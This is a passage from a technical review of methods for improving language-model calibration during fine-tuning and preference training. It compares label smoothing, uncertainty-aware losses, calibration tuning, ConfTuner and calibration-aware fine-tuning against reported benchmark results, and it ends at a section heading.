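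Proper scores also differ in how strongly they push a model towards certainty. With two options, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the logit is $p - y$, and that of the squared error is $2(p - y)\,p(1 - p)$. When the model gives a right answer a probability of 0.99, these are about −0.01 and −0.0002, so the squared error almost stops raising the confidence while the log loss continues. This may help explain a result that Bohdal and colleagues report for an 18-layer image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Its test ECE was 4.2% with cross-entropy and 4.4% with an added MMCE penalty. Training on the Brier score alone reduced it to 1.2%, slightly better than the 1.4% from their own two-level method. However, the weaker gradient is a drawback when a model is already overconfident. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the log-loss gradient is 0.99 and the squared-error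 gradient is only 0.02, so a Brier term does little to correct the model's most confident mistakes.

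## Which losses improve calibration during supervised fine-tuning?

Changing the loss can prevent much of the overconfidence that SFT causes. The simplest change, label smoothing, often greatly lowers ECE with little effect on accuracy, but it lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Other losses depend on whether the model got each token or the whole answer right. Training on whole answers requires a way to grade them, but it can improve the confidence that users read.

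### Label smoothing

Label smoothing removes the incentive to push the right option's probability to 1. It mixes the label with a uniform distribution over all $K$ options. With a smoothing rate of $\varepsilon$, the right option has a target of $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$ and every other option has a target of $\varepsilon/K$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and there are four options, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025.

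The loss reaches its minimum of 0.35 when the model's probabilities equal these targets, which puts the right option's logit about 3.6 above the others. If the model raises the right option's probability to 0.999 and splits the rest evenly, the loss rises to 0.60, whereas ordinary log loss would fall.

Smoothed log loss is not a proper score. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a group of four-option questions that the model can't tell apart. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average target for A is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.025 = 0.655, so a model that fitted plenty of fresh data perfectly would be underconfident. Smoothing helps because ordinary SFT usually causes more overconfidence than smoothing causes underconfidence. The best $\varepsilon$ depends on how overconfident the model would otherwise be, which the loss doesn't measure.

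*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* connects the method to constraints on the logits. Let $d_k$ be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of option $k$. If every gap were zero, all the logits would be equal and the model would be guessing at random. A linear penalty for breaking this constraint is the average gap. Label smoothing instead adds a multiple of $S = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k$, and the two are close:

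$$S - \ln K \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} d_k \;\le\; S$$

With a softmax, $S$ equals $\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$ minus the average logit. Because $\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$ is at least the largest logit and at most $\ln K$ above it, the gap between the largest logit and the average logit is between $S - \ln K$ and $S$. For the logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, the gap is 1.25 and the bounds are 0.36 and 1.74.

Label smoothing is therefore roughly a fixed-weight penalty for violating a constraint that nobody wants the model to satisfy. The constraint doesn't include accuracy, so the penalty is just as strong for a calibrated model as for an overconfident one.

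### How much smoothing helps

The same paper reports fine-tuning experiments with three pretrained models on three public collections of instructions and responses. The options here are all the tokens in the vocabulary, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the target for the right token is almost exactly 0.9. The table gives ECE on MMLU without and with smoothing.

| Fine-tuning data | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Gemma-2-2B (%) |
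|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4 → 9.4 | 11.3 → 7.3 | 34.3 → 12.5 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 9.6 → 2.8 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 34.1 → 2.0 |
| OpenHermes | 7.1 → 1.4 | 3.8 → 1.6 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

ECE also fell in all 18 comparisons on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short text. Accuracy never changed by more than about one percentage point. The HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma after fine-tuning on Alpaca are identical, which looks like a copying error, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on them.

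Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, ran similar experiments and tested the models on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. Smoothing lowered the average ECE for every combination of model and fine-tuning data. With OpenHermes, the average fell from 31.7% to 4.4% for Gemma and from 7.1% to 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Smoothing also helped in languages absent from the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, for example, ordinary SFT raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing prevented much of that rise in confidence.

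Smoothing helped less on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options. ECE fell by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points for Mistral and Llama, and stayed above 10% for both. When Llama was fine-tuned on OpenHermes, its accuracy was also 35% with smoothing and 26% without. Softer targets don't obviously explain this difference, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in ECE came from better confidence estimates.

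### Where smoothing fails

Label smoothing sometimes made calibration worse. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral on Alpaca and tested it in Amharic, ECE was 14.4% without smoothing, 20.4% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 32.1% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing. The model's probabilities became more concentrated, although smoothing is meant to spread them out. ECE also rose in Czech, from 19.6% to 23.1% and then 28.5%. In English, ECE fell, but accuracy dropped from 54% without smoothing to 47% at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. These failures all involve one model and one dataset, but they show that developers can't assume a standard $\varepsilon$ is safe.

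In the 2025 experiments, smoothing also improved calibration more in larger models, with a clear effect for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a smaller one for the 3-billion model and the smallest for the 1-billion model. The proposed explanation is that small models with large vocabularies can't become very confident. The last layer computes the logits from $D$ numbers, where $D$ is the model's hidden size. If those numbers and the layer's weights are bounded, the largest possible gap between one logit and all the others grows only with $\sqrt{D}$.

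Suppose the largest possible logit gap is 20 in a model with hidden size $D$ = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The top token can then reach a probability of 0.9997. If $D$ is 2,048, the largest gap shrinks to 14.1 and the maximum probability falls to 0.92. A larger vocabulary lowers the maximum further because more tokens share the remaining probability. When a model has a small hidden size and a large vocabulary, label smoothing has little overconfidence to remove and makes underconfidence worse.

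The bound is correct, but it probably does not explain the results. Gemma-2-2B has a small hidden size (2,304) and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident model after ordinary SFT and gained the most from smoothing. The paper attributes this to Gemma's soft cap on its logits, but a soft cap compresses large logits, which by itself should make extreme confidence harder to reach. Also, the bound limits a token's probability among the whole vocabulary, and a model can be far more confident when one compares only the letters A to D.

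Smoothing also requires the logits of every token in the vocabulary at every position, so it doesn't work with some memory-saving implementations of log loss. For a batch of 8,192 tokens on Gemma-2-2B, a standard implementation used 28 gigabytes to compute the loss and its gradients, while a custom program written for the 2025 paper used 1.2 gigabytes.

### Penalising confident mistakes at each token

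Label smoothing treats all predictions alike. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, instead check whether the model's most probable token matches the next token of the training text. They want the model to be certain where it matches and uncertain where it doesn't. Their uncertainty-aware loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} p_i \ln \tanh(H_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} (1 - p_i)\ln\bigl(1 - \tanh(H_i)\bigr)$$

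where $R$ and $W$ are the positions at which the top token is right and wrong, and $p_i$ is the top token's probability. $H_i$ is the entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The tanh function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The table gives the loss for two predictions.

| Prediction | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|
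| Confident ($p$ = 0.9, $H$ = 0.4) | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Unsure ($p$ = 0.4, $H$ = 1.5) | 1.41 | 0.04 |

This loss trains the model to separate right tokens from wrong ones, but it doesn't set the level of confidence correctly. It averages the right and wrong positions separately, so the size of each group doesn't affect the loss. If a model can't distinguish its right predictions from its wrong ones and gives them all the same confidence, the loss is the same whether 60% or 95% of them are right. The confidence that minimises the loss is therefore also the same, about 0.68 with two possible tokens.

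Krishnan and colleagues tested the loss on free-form questions from CoQA, where the answer is in a passage, and from TriviaQA, where the answer has to come from what the model learned in training. They trained on a fifth of each dataset and tested on the rest. They counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer.

| Model and dataset | ECE, ordinary SFT → new loss (%) | Accuracy, ordinary SFT → new loss (%) |
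|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 3.4 → 0.9 | 92.5 → 92.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, CoQA | 3.2 → 0.8 | 94.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 24.1 → 20.9 | 65.3 → 71.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 22.4 → 13.7 | 69.7 → 77.1 |

The CoQA results are good evidence of better calibration, because ECE fell by about three quarters while accuracy hardly changed. On TriviaQA, most of the improvement in ECE over ordinary SFT came from higher accuracy, since the models trained with the new loss were right more often but about as confident. Average confidence, roughly estimated as accuracy plus ECE, was 89% and 92% for the two versions of the smaller model and 92% and 91% for those of the larger one. Ordinary SFT was also a weak baseline on TriviaQA, because it had lowered the accuracy of both pretrained models by at least five points. The exact gain for the smaller model is uncertain, because another table in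 the paper gives its accuracies as 63.9% and 67.5%.

The ranking of answers improved similarly. Krishnan and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. For Llama-2-7B, the AUROC of this measure rose from 0.69 to 0.77 on CoQA but only from 0.837 to 0.842 on TriviaQA. In a model that answers questions about images, combining the new loss with ordinary log loss raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.66 but lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 56.4%.

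### Training a model to judge its own answer

Token probabilities depend on wording, so a loss on individual tokens can only indirectly calibrate confidence in a whole answer. *Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) developed an early alternative for language models, calibration tuning, from the self-evaluation experiments of Kadavath and colleagues. The model answers a question and is then asked whether its answer is correct, with the options "no" and "yes". Its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no".

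During training, a grader marks the model's answer right or wrong, and the model is trained with log loss on the option that matches the grade. This loss is a proper scoring rule for whether the answer is right, which ordinary SFT doesn't provide. For multiple-choice questions, the grader only has to compare letters. For free-form answers, Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which agreed with human graders much more often than a simple text match did.

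Training on the second question could also change how the model answers the first. To limit this, the loss includes a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new probabilities of the answer tokens. This divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.

On MMLU, calibration tuning lowered the ECE of an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B from 15.3% to 12.1%, with confidence measured by asking the model whether its answer was correct. The ECE of the same model's answer probabilities was 22.7%, so asking this question reduced ECE more than training on it did. Training also raised the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no judgments from 53% to 64%. The initial 53% was close to chance because only about half of the model's answers were correct.

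ECE was slightly lower when calibration tuning used different datasets from the earlier instruction tuning (12.1%) than when it used the same ones (13.2%). This may be because a model makes fewer mistakes on questions it has already trained on, and so has fewer to learn from.

### Training the percentage that the model writes

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply a proper score to verbalised confidence. The model writes its answer and then a confidence from 0% to 100%. Let $q_i$ be the probability that it writes the number $i$, after dividing by the total for all the allowed numbers, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The tokenised Brier score is

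$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

with $N = 100$ for percentages. It is the average Brier score of the numbers the model might write.

If the answer has a chance $\eta$ of being right, the expected penalty for writing $i$ is $(i/N - \eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$, as with the ordinary Brier score. The expected loss is the average of these fixed penalties, weighted by the $q_i$, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the $i$ for which $i/N$ is nearest $\eta$. If the answer has a 66.7% chance of being right, the model minimizes its expected loss by writing 67% every time.

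Ordinary SFT on the same feedback would teach the model to alternate between extreme confidence values instead of stating its chance of being right. Suppose the training text had "100%" after every right answer and "0%" after every wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time on questions it can't tell apart, log loss is lowest when it writes 100% in 70% of cases and 0% in the rest. Those numbers average 70%, but a user who sees only one of them learns nothing useful. The expected tokenised Brier score is 0.42 for this mixture and 0.21 for always writing 70%.

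Like other proper scores, this one still rewards certainty on questions the model has memorised. Li and colleagues kept training short, with two or three passes over 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. GPT-4o graded the answers. Qwen and Ministral gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 9 instead of as a percentage. The table shows the results on HotpotQA's test questions.

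| Model | ECE, before → after (%) | AUROC, before → after | Accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 4.1 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 36.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 → 42.1 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 29.0 → 28.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 67.7 → 10.3 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 31.6 → 30.4 |

Ministral's stated confidence was nearly useless for ranking answers before training and fairly informative afterward. Training mostly lowered Llama's overall confidence. Qwen remained badly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 71% and an accuracy of 29%.

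Accuracy sometimes fell noticeably after training, though Li and colleagues describe it as comparable. On StrategyQA, a test of implicit reasoning, Llama went from 71.1% to 66.8% and Ministral from 67.7% to 62.0%, but Ministral's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by five points. The loss applies only to the confidence, which the model writes after its answer, so it doesn't reward worse answers. But training changes weights that the model also uses to answer. Llama sometimes left out its confidence or repeated itself until Li and colleagues added an ordinary SFT loss, which also improved its ECE on HotpotQA from 7.2% to 4.1%.

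Other comparisons suggest that Llama already had much of the information needed to judge its answers. Li and colleagues trained only a single output layer to predict confidence. Over five datasets, it had an average ECE of 13.1% and an AUROC of 0.656, not far behind ConfTuner's 10.8% and 0.674. Without either kind of training, Llama had an AUROC of 0.669 when it was asked whether its answer was true and the probability was used as its confidence. Its ECE was much worse, at 34.3%, but the similar AUROC means that most of this difference came from the level of confidence, which a fitted correction might also have fixed.

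The order of the output also matters. When the trained Llama gave its confidence before its answer, average ECE rose to 17.7% and AUROC fell to 0.643, probably because the confidence couldn't be based on an answer that hadn't been written yet.

### Choosing a loss

The methods improve different kinds of confidence, so the choice depends first on which one people will use.

| Method | Needed for training | Confidence it improves | Effect on accuracy |
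|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Ordinary SFT data; all logits | Token probabilities | Usually within a point; large losses possible at higher $\varepsilon$ |
| Uncertainty-aware loss | Ordinary SFT data; all logits | Token probabilities and agreement among samples | Better than ordinary SFT on TriviaQA; 2.5 points lower on image questions |
| Calibration tuning | Graded answers; logits for "yes" and "no" | Probability of "yes" to a second question | None, according to Kapoor and colleagues |
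| ConfTuner | Graded answers; logits for the confidence numbers | Verbalised confidence | From about 6 points lower to 5 points higher |

Label smoothing is the easiest loss to add to an existing training run and has been tested on the most models and datasets. It is a sensible default for a model whose token probabilities will feed into other software. ConfTuner is more suitable for a chatbot, since users can't see token probabilities. It can also help with closed models whose logits are unavailable. Li and colleagues used it to train Llama to state a confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Over five datasets, Llama's stated confidence had an average ECE of 9.7%, compared with 16.4% for GPT-4o's own.

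These papers don't establish which loss is best overall. Krishnan and colleagues compared their loss with calibration tuning and found that theirs gave a lower ECE in all four combinations of Llama model and dataset. But they trained their own models on CoQA and TriviaQA, and used calibration-tuned models that Kapoor and colleagues had already trained on other data. Their AUROC comparison also used token probabilities and sampled answers instead of the yes-or-no question that calibration tuning trains models to answer.

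## Can a calibration penalty repair a model after preference training?

Fine-tuning a preference-trained model on labelled multiple-choice questions can restore much of its calibration, but the penalty seems to contribute little. The main evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who proposed a theory of when repair is possible, derived a training method and tested it on four models. They trained their best-calibrated models without the penalty, and these had expected calibration errors of 2.4% to 6.5%, down from 14.2% to 20.1%. When four of the same researchers reran the method in 2026 with different settings, three of the four models ended up worse calibrated than before.

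Xiao and colleagues repair the model after preference training because developers often have only its final version. *CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a calibration term to preference training itself. Unless stated otherwise, confidence here means the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of A to D.

### The most accurate calibrated model

In their theory, Xiao and colleagues treat the writer of a test as a random process that puts the right answer at A, B, C or D with certain probabilities for each question. A model that reproduced these probabilities would be calibrated. Giving every option 25% would count as calibrated, and so would always giving the right option a probability of 1. The target given earlier is the most accurate model with an ECE of zero that current architectures and training methods can produce, and its accuracy is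 called the critical accuracy.

Suppose the critical accuracy is 60%. A model with 55% accuracy is then in the "calibratable regime", where it could reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy. A model with 70% accuracy is in the "non-calibratable regime". It must have some calibration error, because otherwise it would be a calibrated model more accurate than the target.

To bound the error, Xiao and colleagues define the target calibration error (TCE), the average distance between the model's option probabilities $\hat p_j$ and the target's $p^*_j$:

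$$\text{TCE} = E_x\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl|p^*_j(x) - \hat p_j(x)\bigr|$$

If the target gives four options 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and the model gives them 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, this question contributes 0.1. The main result is a chain of two inequalities:

$$\text{class-wise ECE} \;\le\; \text{TCE} \;\le\; 2\,\bigl|\text{ACC}(\pi^*) - \text{ACC}(\pi)\bigr|$$

If the critical accuracy were 60%, the limit on TCE for a model with 70% accuracy would be 0.2. But the proof only shows that at each accuracy, some model has a TCE within twice the gap between its accuracy and the critical accuracy. Other models with the same accuracy can have much larger errors, and Xiao and colleagues regard these as badly trained and easy to improve. The factor of 2 is also larger than necessary, because TCE divides by the number of options and the proof drops that division. Restoring it gives a limit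 of half the gap for four options.

### Does higher accuracy have to cost calibration?

Nobody can compute the critical accuracy of a real model, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. They infer the regime from the outcome of training, concluding that a model was calibratable if its ECE falls and its accuracy doesn't. A developer therefore can't use the theory to predict whether a repair will work.

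A more serious problem is that the bounds on TCE assume a model that can assign any probabilities to the answers to any question, although Xiao and colleagues want the target to reflect the limits of current language models. Such a model could assign a probability of 1 to every right answer, for an accuracy of 100% and an ECE of zero. The critical accuracy would then be 100%, and no model could be in the non-calibratable regime.

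The first inequality in the chain can also fail. Its proof treats the target's probabilities as the true chances of each option being right, but a calibrated model of limited accuracy can give probabilities that differ from those chances. Suppose only two models are available. The first gives every option 25% and is calibrated, so it is the target. The second always gives the right option 28% and the other three 24%. Its TCE is only 0.015, but its class-wise ECE is 0.36 because the options it rates at 28% are always right and the rest are always wrong.

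A simple change to a model's probabilities can also remove calibration error without lowering accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 83% of questions but 99% confident in each answer. If its chosen option is instead given 0.83 every time, and the remaining 0.17 is split among the other options, its ECE falls to zero and its answers stay the same. Class-wise ECE also falls to zero if each letter the model chooses has its own set of probabilities, matching how often each option is right when the model chooses that letter. This keeps the model's answers as long as the chosen letter is right more often than any other.

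With a given training method, it may still be hard to raise accuracy and keep ECE low at the same time. That difficulty is a weakness of the method, and the theory gives no good reason to think it is unavoidable.

### Training towards each bin's accuracy

The method replaces accuracy with an SFT loss and ECE with a squared error. Xiao and colleagues use two versions of the SFT loss. The first trains the model only on the answer letter $y$:

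$$L_{\text{SFT1}} = -\ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

The second also trains it to predict the text of the question and options, token by token:

$$L_{\text{SFT2}} = -\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \sum_{t=2}^{T} \ln \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

One medical training question asks which of four options is very difficult to induce antibodies against, and the answer is A, polysaccharide. The first loss trains the model only to output "A", while the second also trains it on the wording of the question and the options.

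The calibration term needs a target probability for each option. The top option's target is the model's accuracy on the questions in that confidence bin. If 200 training questions fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 and the model gets 150 of them right, the top option's target is 0.75 for all 200. This target changes after each pass through the data. Xiao and colleagues modelled the procedure on expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with unobserved quantities. The E-step sorts the questions into bins. The M-step counts the right answers in each bin and trains the model towards the resulting targets.

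The other three options share the remaining 0.25. Their targets come from the formula $\alpha \tanh(\gamma \hat p_j) + \beta$, with constants chosen so that the three targets sum to 0.25. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.85, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02, the constants suggested in the paper's appendix, where $\beta = \alpha$, produce targets of about 0.750, 0.088, 0.086 and 0.077. The order stays the same, but the differences between the last three options nearly disappear. With these constants, the least likely option always gets more than half the target of the second choice, even if a much lower probability would be justified.

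The calibration term is the mean squared difference between these targets and the model's probabilities:

$$L_{\text{cal}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j}\bigl(p_j(x) - \hat p_j(x)\bigr)^2$$

It equals about 0.004 for this question. The full loss is $L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{cal}}$.

EM's well-known convergence guarantees don't apply to the procedure Xiao and colleagues ran. The guarantees would require cross-entropy instead of squared error, questions with only two options, and direct optimisation of the probabilities instead of a network's weights. The targets also come from the training questions, so they stop constraining a model once it has memorised those questions, as does any ECE penalty computed on training data.

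### What the experiments found

Xiao and colleagues chose four poorly calibrated models: three trained with DPO (Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, OLMo 2 7B and a version of Mistral-7B) and Vicuna-7B. They had also looked at Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B, but its calibration was already decent. They label Vicuna an RLHF model, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT. The study is therefore mostly evidence about DPO.

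They pooled questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA (a collection from Indian medical entrance exams), and used 3,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained for five passes through the data with QLoRA, which compresses the original weights and trains a small add-on.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) uses the answer-only loss. Regularised CFT (RCFT) uses the loss that includes the question, plus the calibration term with λ = 1. The table gives results on the 2,000 test questions.

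| Model | ECE before (%) | ECE, CFT (%) | ECE, RCFT (%) | Accuracy before → CFT → RCFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 62.3 → 64.1 → 83.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 43.4 → 44.8 → 60.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 62.1 → 66.1 → 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 63.3 → 65.1 → 83.0 |

CFT removed between two thirds and seven eighths of the calibration error and slightly improved accuracy. RCFT removed less of the error but raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the models gaining knowledge from the question text, which moves them into the non-calibratable regime.

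There is reason to doubt that the accuracy gain reflects new knowledge. RCFT was no more accurate than CFT on ARC-Challenge, which neither method used for training. Llama scored 79.9% with RCFT and 80.0% with CFT, and the two methods were within about 1.5 points of each other for the other three models. If the models had learned science or medicine from the 3,000 training questions, they should have improved at least a little on ARC-Challenge. Similar or duplicate questions in the training and test sets could explain the pattern, but Xiao and colleagues don't report checking for them.

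### The penalty did little of the work

The CFT results in the table come from training with λ = 0, which removes the calibration term. Xiao and colleagues say that adding the term gave similar results, so they report the simpler version. In these results, "calibration-aware fine-tuning" is therefore ordinary SFT on the correct answer letters.

This makes sense given how log loss behaves. Suppose the model assigns confidences of 0.85, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.02 to the four options on each of the 200 questions in the earlier bin. The average gradient of the log loss with respect to the top option's logit is confidence minus accuracy, or 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, so training already lowers the confidence. With λ = 1, the calibration term adds about 0.008 to this gradient. A short period of SFT on labelled questions therefore supplies the information about right answers that DPO lacks.

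Xiao and colleagues give two explanations that don't fit together well. In the main text, they credit the domain knowledge that the models learn from the questions. In the appendix, they say that CFT teaches patterns rather than knowledge, and so reduces overconfidence while leaving accuracy largely unchanged. The appendix's explanation fits the results better, since accuracy rose by only one to four points.

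For RCFT, the appendix compares several values of λ. Each cell below gives ECE and then accuracy, both in percent.

| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 (RCFT) | λ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 8.8 / 89.6 | 15.4 / 84.1 | 9.0 / 83.4 | 1.8 / 43.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.2 / 83.2 | 16.2 / 73.2 | 4.7 / 60.2 | 10.5 / 38.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.0 / 88.5 | 17.7 / 84.3 | 9.9 / 85.1 | 0.4 / 49.0 |
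| Mistral-7B | 9.8 / 90.9 | 13.2 / 80.9 | 9.8 / 83.0 | 3.7 / 42.2 |

On Llama, OLMo and Mistral, the penalty at λ = 1 lowered accuracy by three to eight points and left ECE unchanged. Llama's average confidence (estimated as accuracy plus ECE) fell from about 98% to 92%, but its accuracy fell by the same amount, so it was as overconfident as before. Only Vicuna became better calibrated, and its accuracy fell by 23 points.

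The smaller weight, 0.4, gave worse accuracy and ECE than no penalty on every model. At 1.8, ECE was lower than with no penalty on all four models, but they were less accurate than before any of this training. With the calibration term alone, accuracy fell to about 25%. Xiao and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off in which λ = 1 gives a good balance, but their numbers support that interpretation for Vicuna at most.

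The penalty looks slightly better when measured by class-wise ECE. Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, this error fell from 9.9% to 8.1% for OLMo and from 7.7% to 4.6% for Vicuna, but it hardly changed for Llama and rose for Mistral.

### Compared with a single temperature

CFT and temperature scaling both need labelled questions, but CFT takes hours of computation and temperature scaling takes almost none, so CFT should perform better to justify the difference. On in-domain ECE, the study's headline measure, CFT had lower error on every model than temperature scaling, which left ECEs of 6.0% to 11.3%. Other measures in the study are less favourable to CFT.

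| Model | Class-wise ECE, in-domain: temperature / CFT (%) | ECE on ARC-Challenge: temperature / CFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 3.4 / 5.8 | 6.8 / 6.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.9 / 5.8 | 2.2 / 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.6 / 8.0 | 11.6 / 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0 / 7.1 | 9.9 / 4.2 |

Temperature scaling had lower class-wise ECE than CFT on all four models, and this metric covers every option. CFT apparently corrected the chosen option's probability better than it corrected the others. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues note that Llama and OLMo stayed miscalibrated after training in plots for individual letters, and that the errors cancelled when they pooled the letters.

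On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CFT on two models, though the difference for Llama is negligible. CFT's apparent best result, a large advantage on OLMo, disappeared when Xiao and colleagues, prompted by a reviewer, recomputed the results with 14 bins instead of ten. The ECE for temperature scaling on OLMo fell from 11.6% to 2.7%, and CFT's rose from 2.3% to 5.7%. Regrouping 2,000 predictions shouldn't change an average gap that much, so something else, such as the fitted temperature, probably differed between the two analyses. With 14 bins, CFT still had the lower ECE in five of the eight comparisons, down from six.

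### Effects on ordinary answers

To check whether the repair undid the preference training, Xiao and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to compare each repaired model's responses with those of the original. GPT-4 chose the CFT version in 51.7% of comparisons for Llama, 46.5% for Vicuna, 62.5% for OLMo and 47.0% for Mistral. For RCFT, the figures ranged from 46.1% to 50.4%.

They also ran two benchmarks in which a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and a test of whether the model gives a higher probability to the response that people preferred. None of these scores changed by more than two percentage points. The results don't always agree. For example, GPT-4 clearly favoured OLMo's CFT responses over the original ones, but OLMo's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 24.2% to 22.9%.

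Together, the scores are decent evidence that this small amount of fine-tuning leaves chat quality roughly intact. The calibration tests used only multiple-choice questions, so they did not measure whether the models' confidence in chat responses is accurate. Xiao and colleagues list free-form answers as future work. They also leave open whether compressed models and low-rank add-ons have their own calibration problems, which matters here because QLoRA uses both.

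### Later tests

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, which shares four authors with the original paper, tests CFT again as a baseline for a new method. It uses the same four models and a similar mix of questions, with ARC-Challenge added.

| Model | ECE before (%) | ECE, CFT (%) | ECE, temperature scaling (%) | Accuracy before → CFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 24.1 | 2.2 | 66.8 → 71.7 |
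| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 23.9 | 2.9 | 44.7 → 56.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 23.7 | 5.9 | 59.7 → 69.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 59.8 → 67.2 |

In 2026, CFT improved only Mistral's calibration, and ECEs after CFT were four to ten times those in 2025. The cause was probably the learning rate, which was 20 times higher. The calibration term had a thousandth of the weight of the task loss, so this too was practically plain SFT. Average confidence after CFT, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, was roughly 49% to 72% in 2025 and 80% to 96% in 2026. The 2026 models learned more from the training questions and became far more confident, which is how SFT commonly causes overconfidence.

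In the 2026 experiments, the researchers tuned their own method but used a single learning rate and penalty weight for CFT on multiple-choice questions, so the experiments aren't a fair test of CFT at its best. The results still show that the repair is fragile, since nearly the same loss fixed the models in one study and damaged most of them in another. A developer would need held-out labelled questions to notice the damage.

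Temperature scaling also did much better in 2026 than in 2025, with ECEs of 2.2% to 5.9%, about as low as CFT's best results. In 2025, the researchers chose the temperature by minimising ECE, but in 2026 they used the usual procedure of minimising log loss. The test questions differ too, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but CFT may have won its original comparison partly because the baseline was weak.

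In another test in the same paper, the models trained on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, and then answered TriviaQA questions. Both datasets call for free-form answers, so only the questions changed between training and testing. Confidence was the share of 20 sampled answers with the same meaning. The average ECE rose from 8.5% before CFT to 13.3% after it. With the best of three penalty weights for each model, it was 11.1%, still higher than before CFT.

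Plain SFT did better in *Know When You're Wrong*, where three Amazon researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, on data from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, news classification, trivia and maths. For tasks with free-form answers, they measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct. SFT without a calibration penalty cut average ECE from 16.3% to 3.4%. It also raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, which means the model got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, something that rescaling with a single temperature can barely do. Training on the same data with GRPO or DPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

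Accuracy depended heavily on the training text. When the Amazon researchers fine-tuned the model on the original solutions to a set of grade-school maths problems, its accuracy on such problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they used correct solutions that the model had written itself, accuracy rose to 94.6%. Xiao and colleagues didn't face this problem because their models answered with a single letter.

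Anyone who still has a model's earlier weights can try to repair its calibration without further training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, average a model's weights from before and after preference training and other alignment steps. They report that some of the averaged models recover much of the lost calibration and are more accurate than either original model.

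## Can calibration be protected during preference training?

Some methods try to keep a model calibrated during preference training instead of recalibrating it afterwards. In tests on small models, they usually lowered ECE, by from one or two percentage points to more than 20. But most of the methods only push confidence up or down, without rewarding the model for confidence that matches its accuracy, and many of the trained models remained badly calibrated.

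### A calibration term inside DPO

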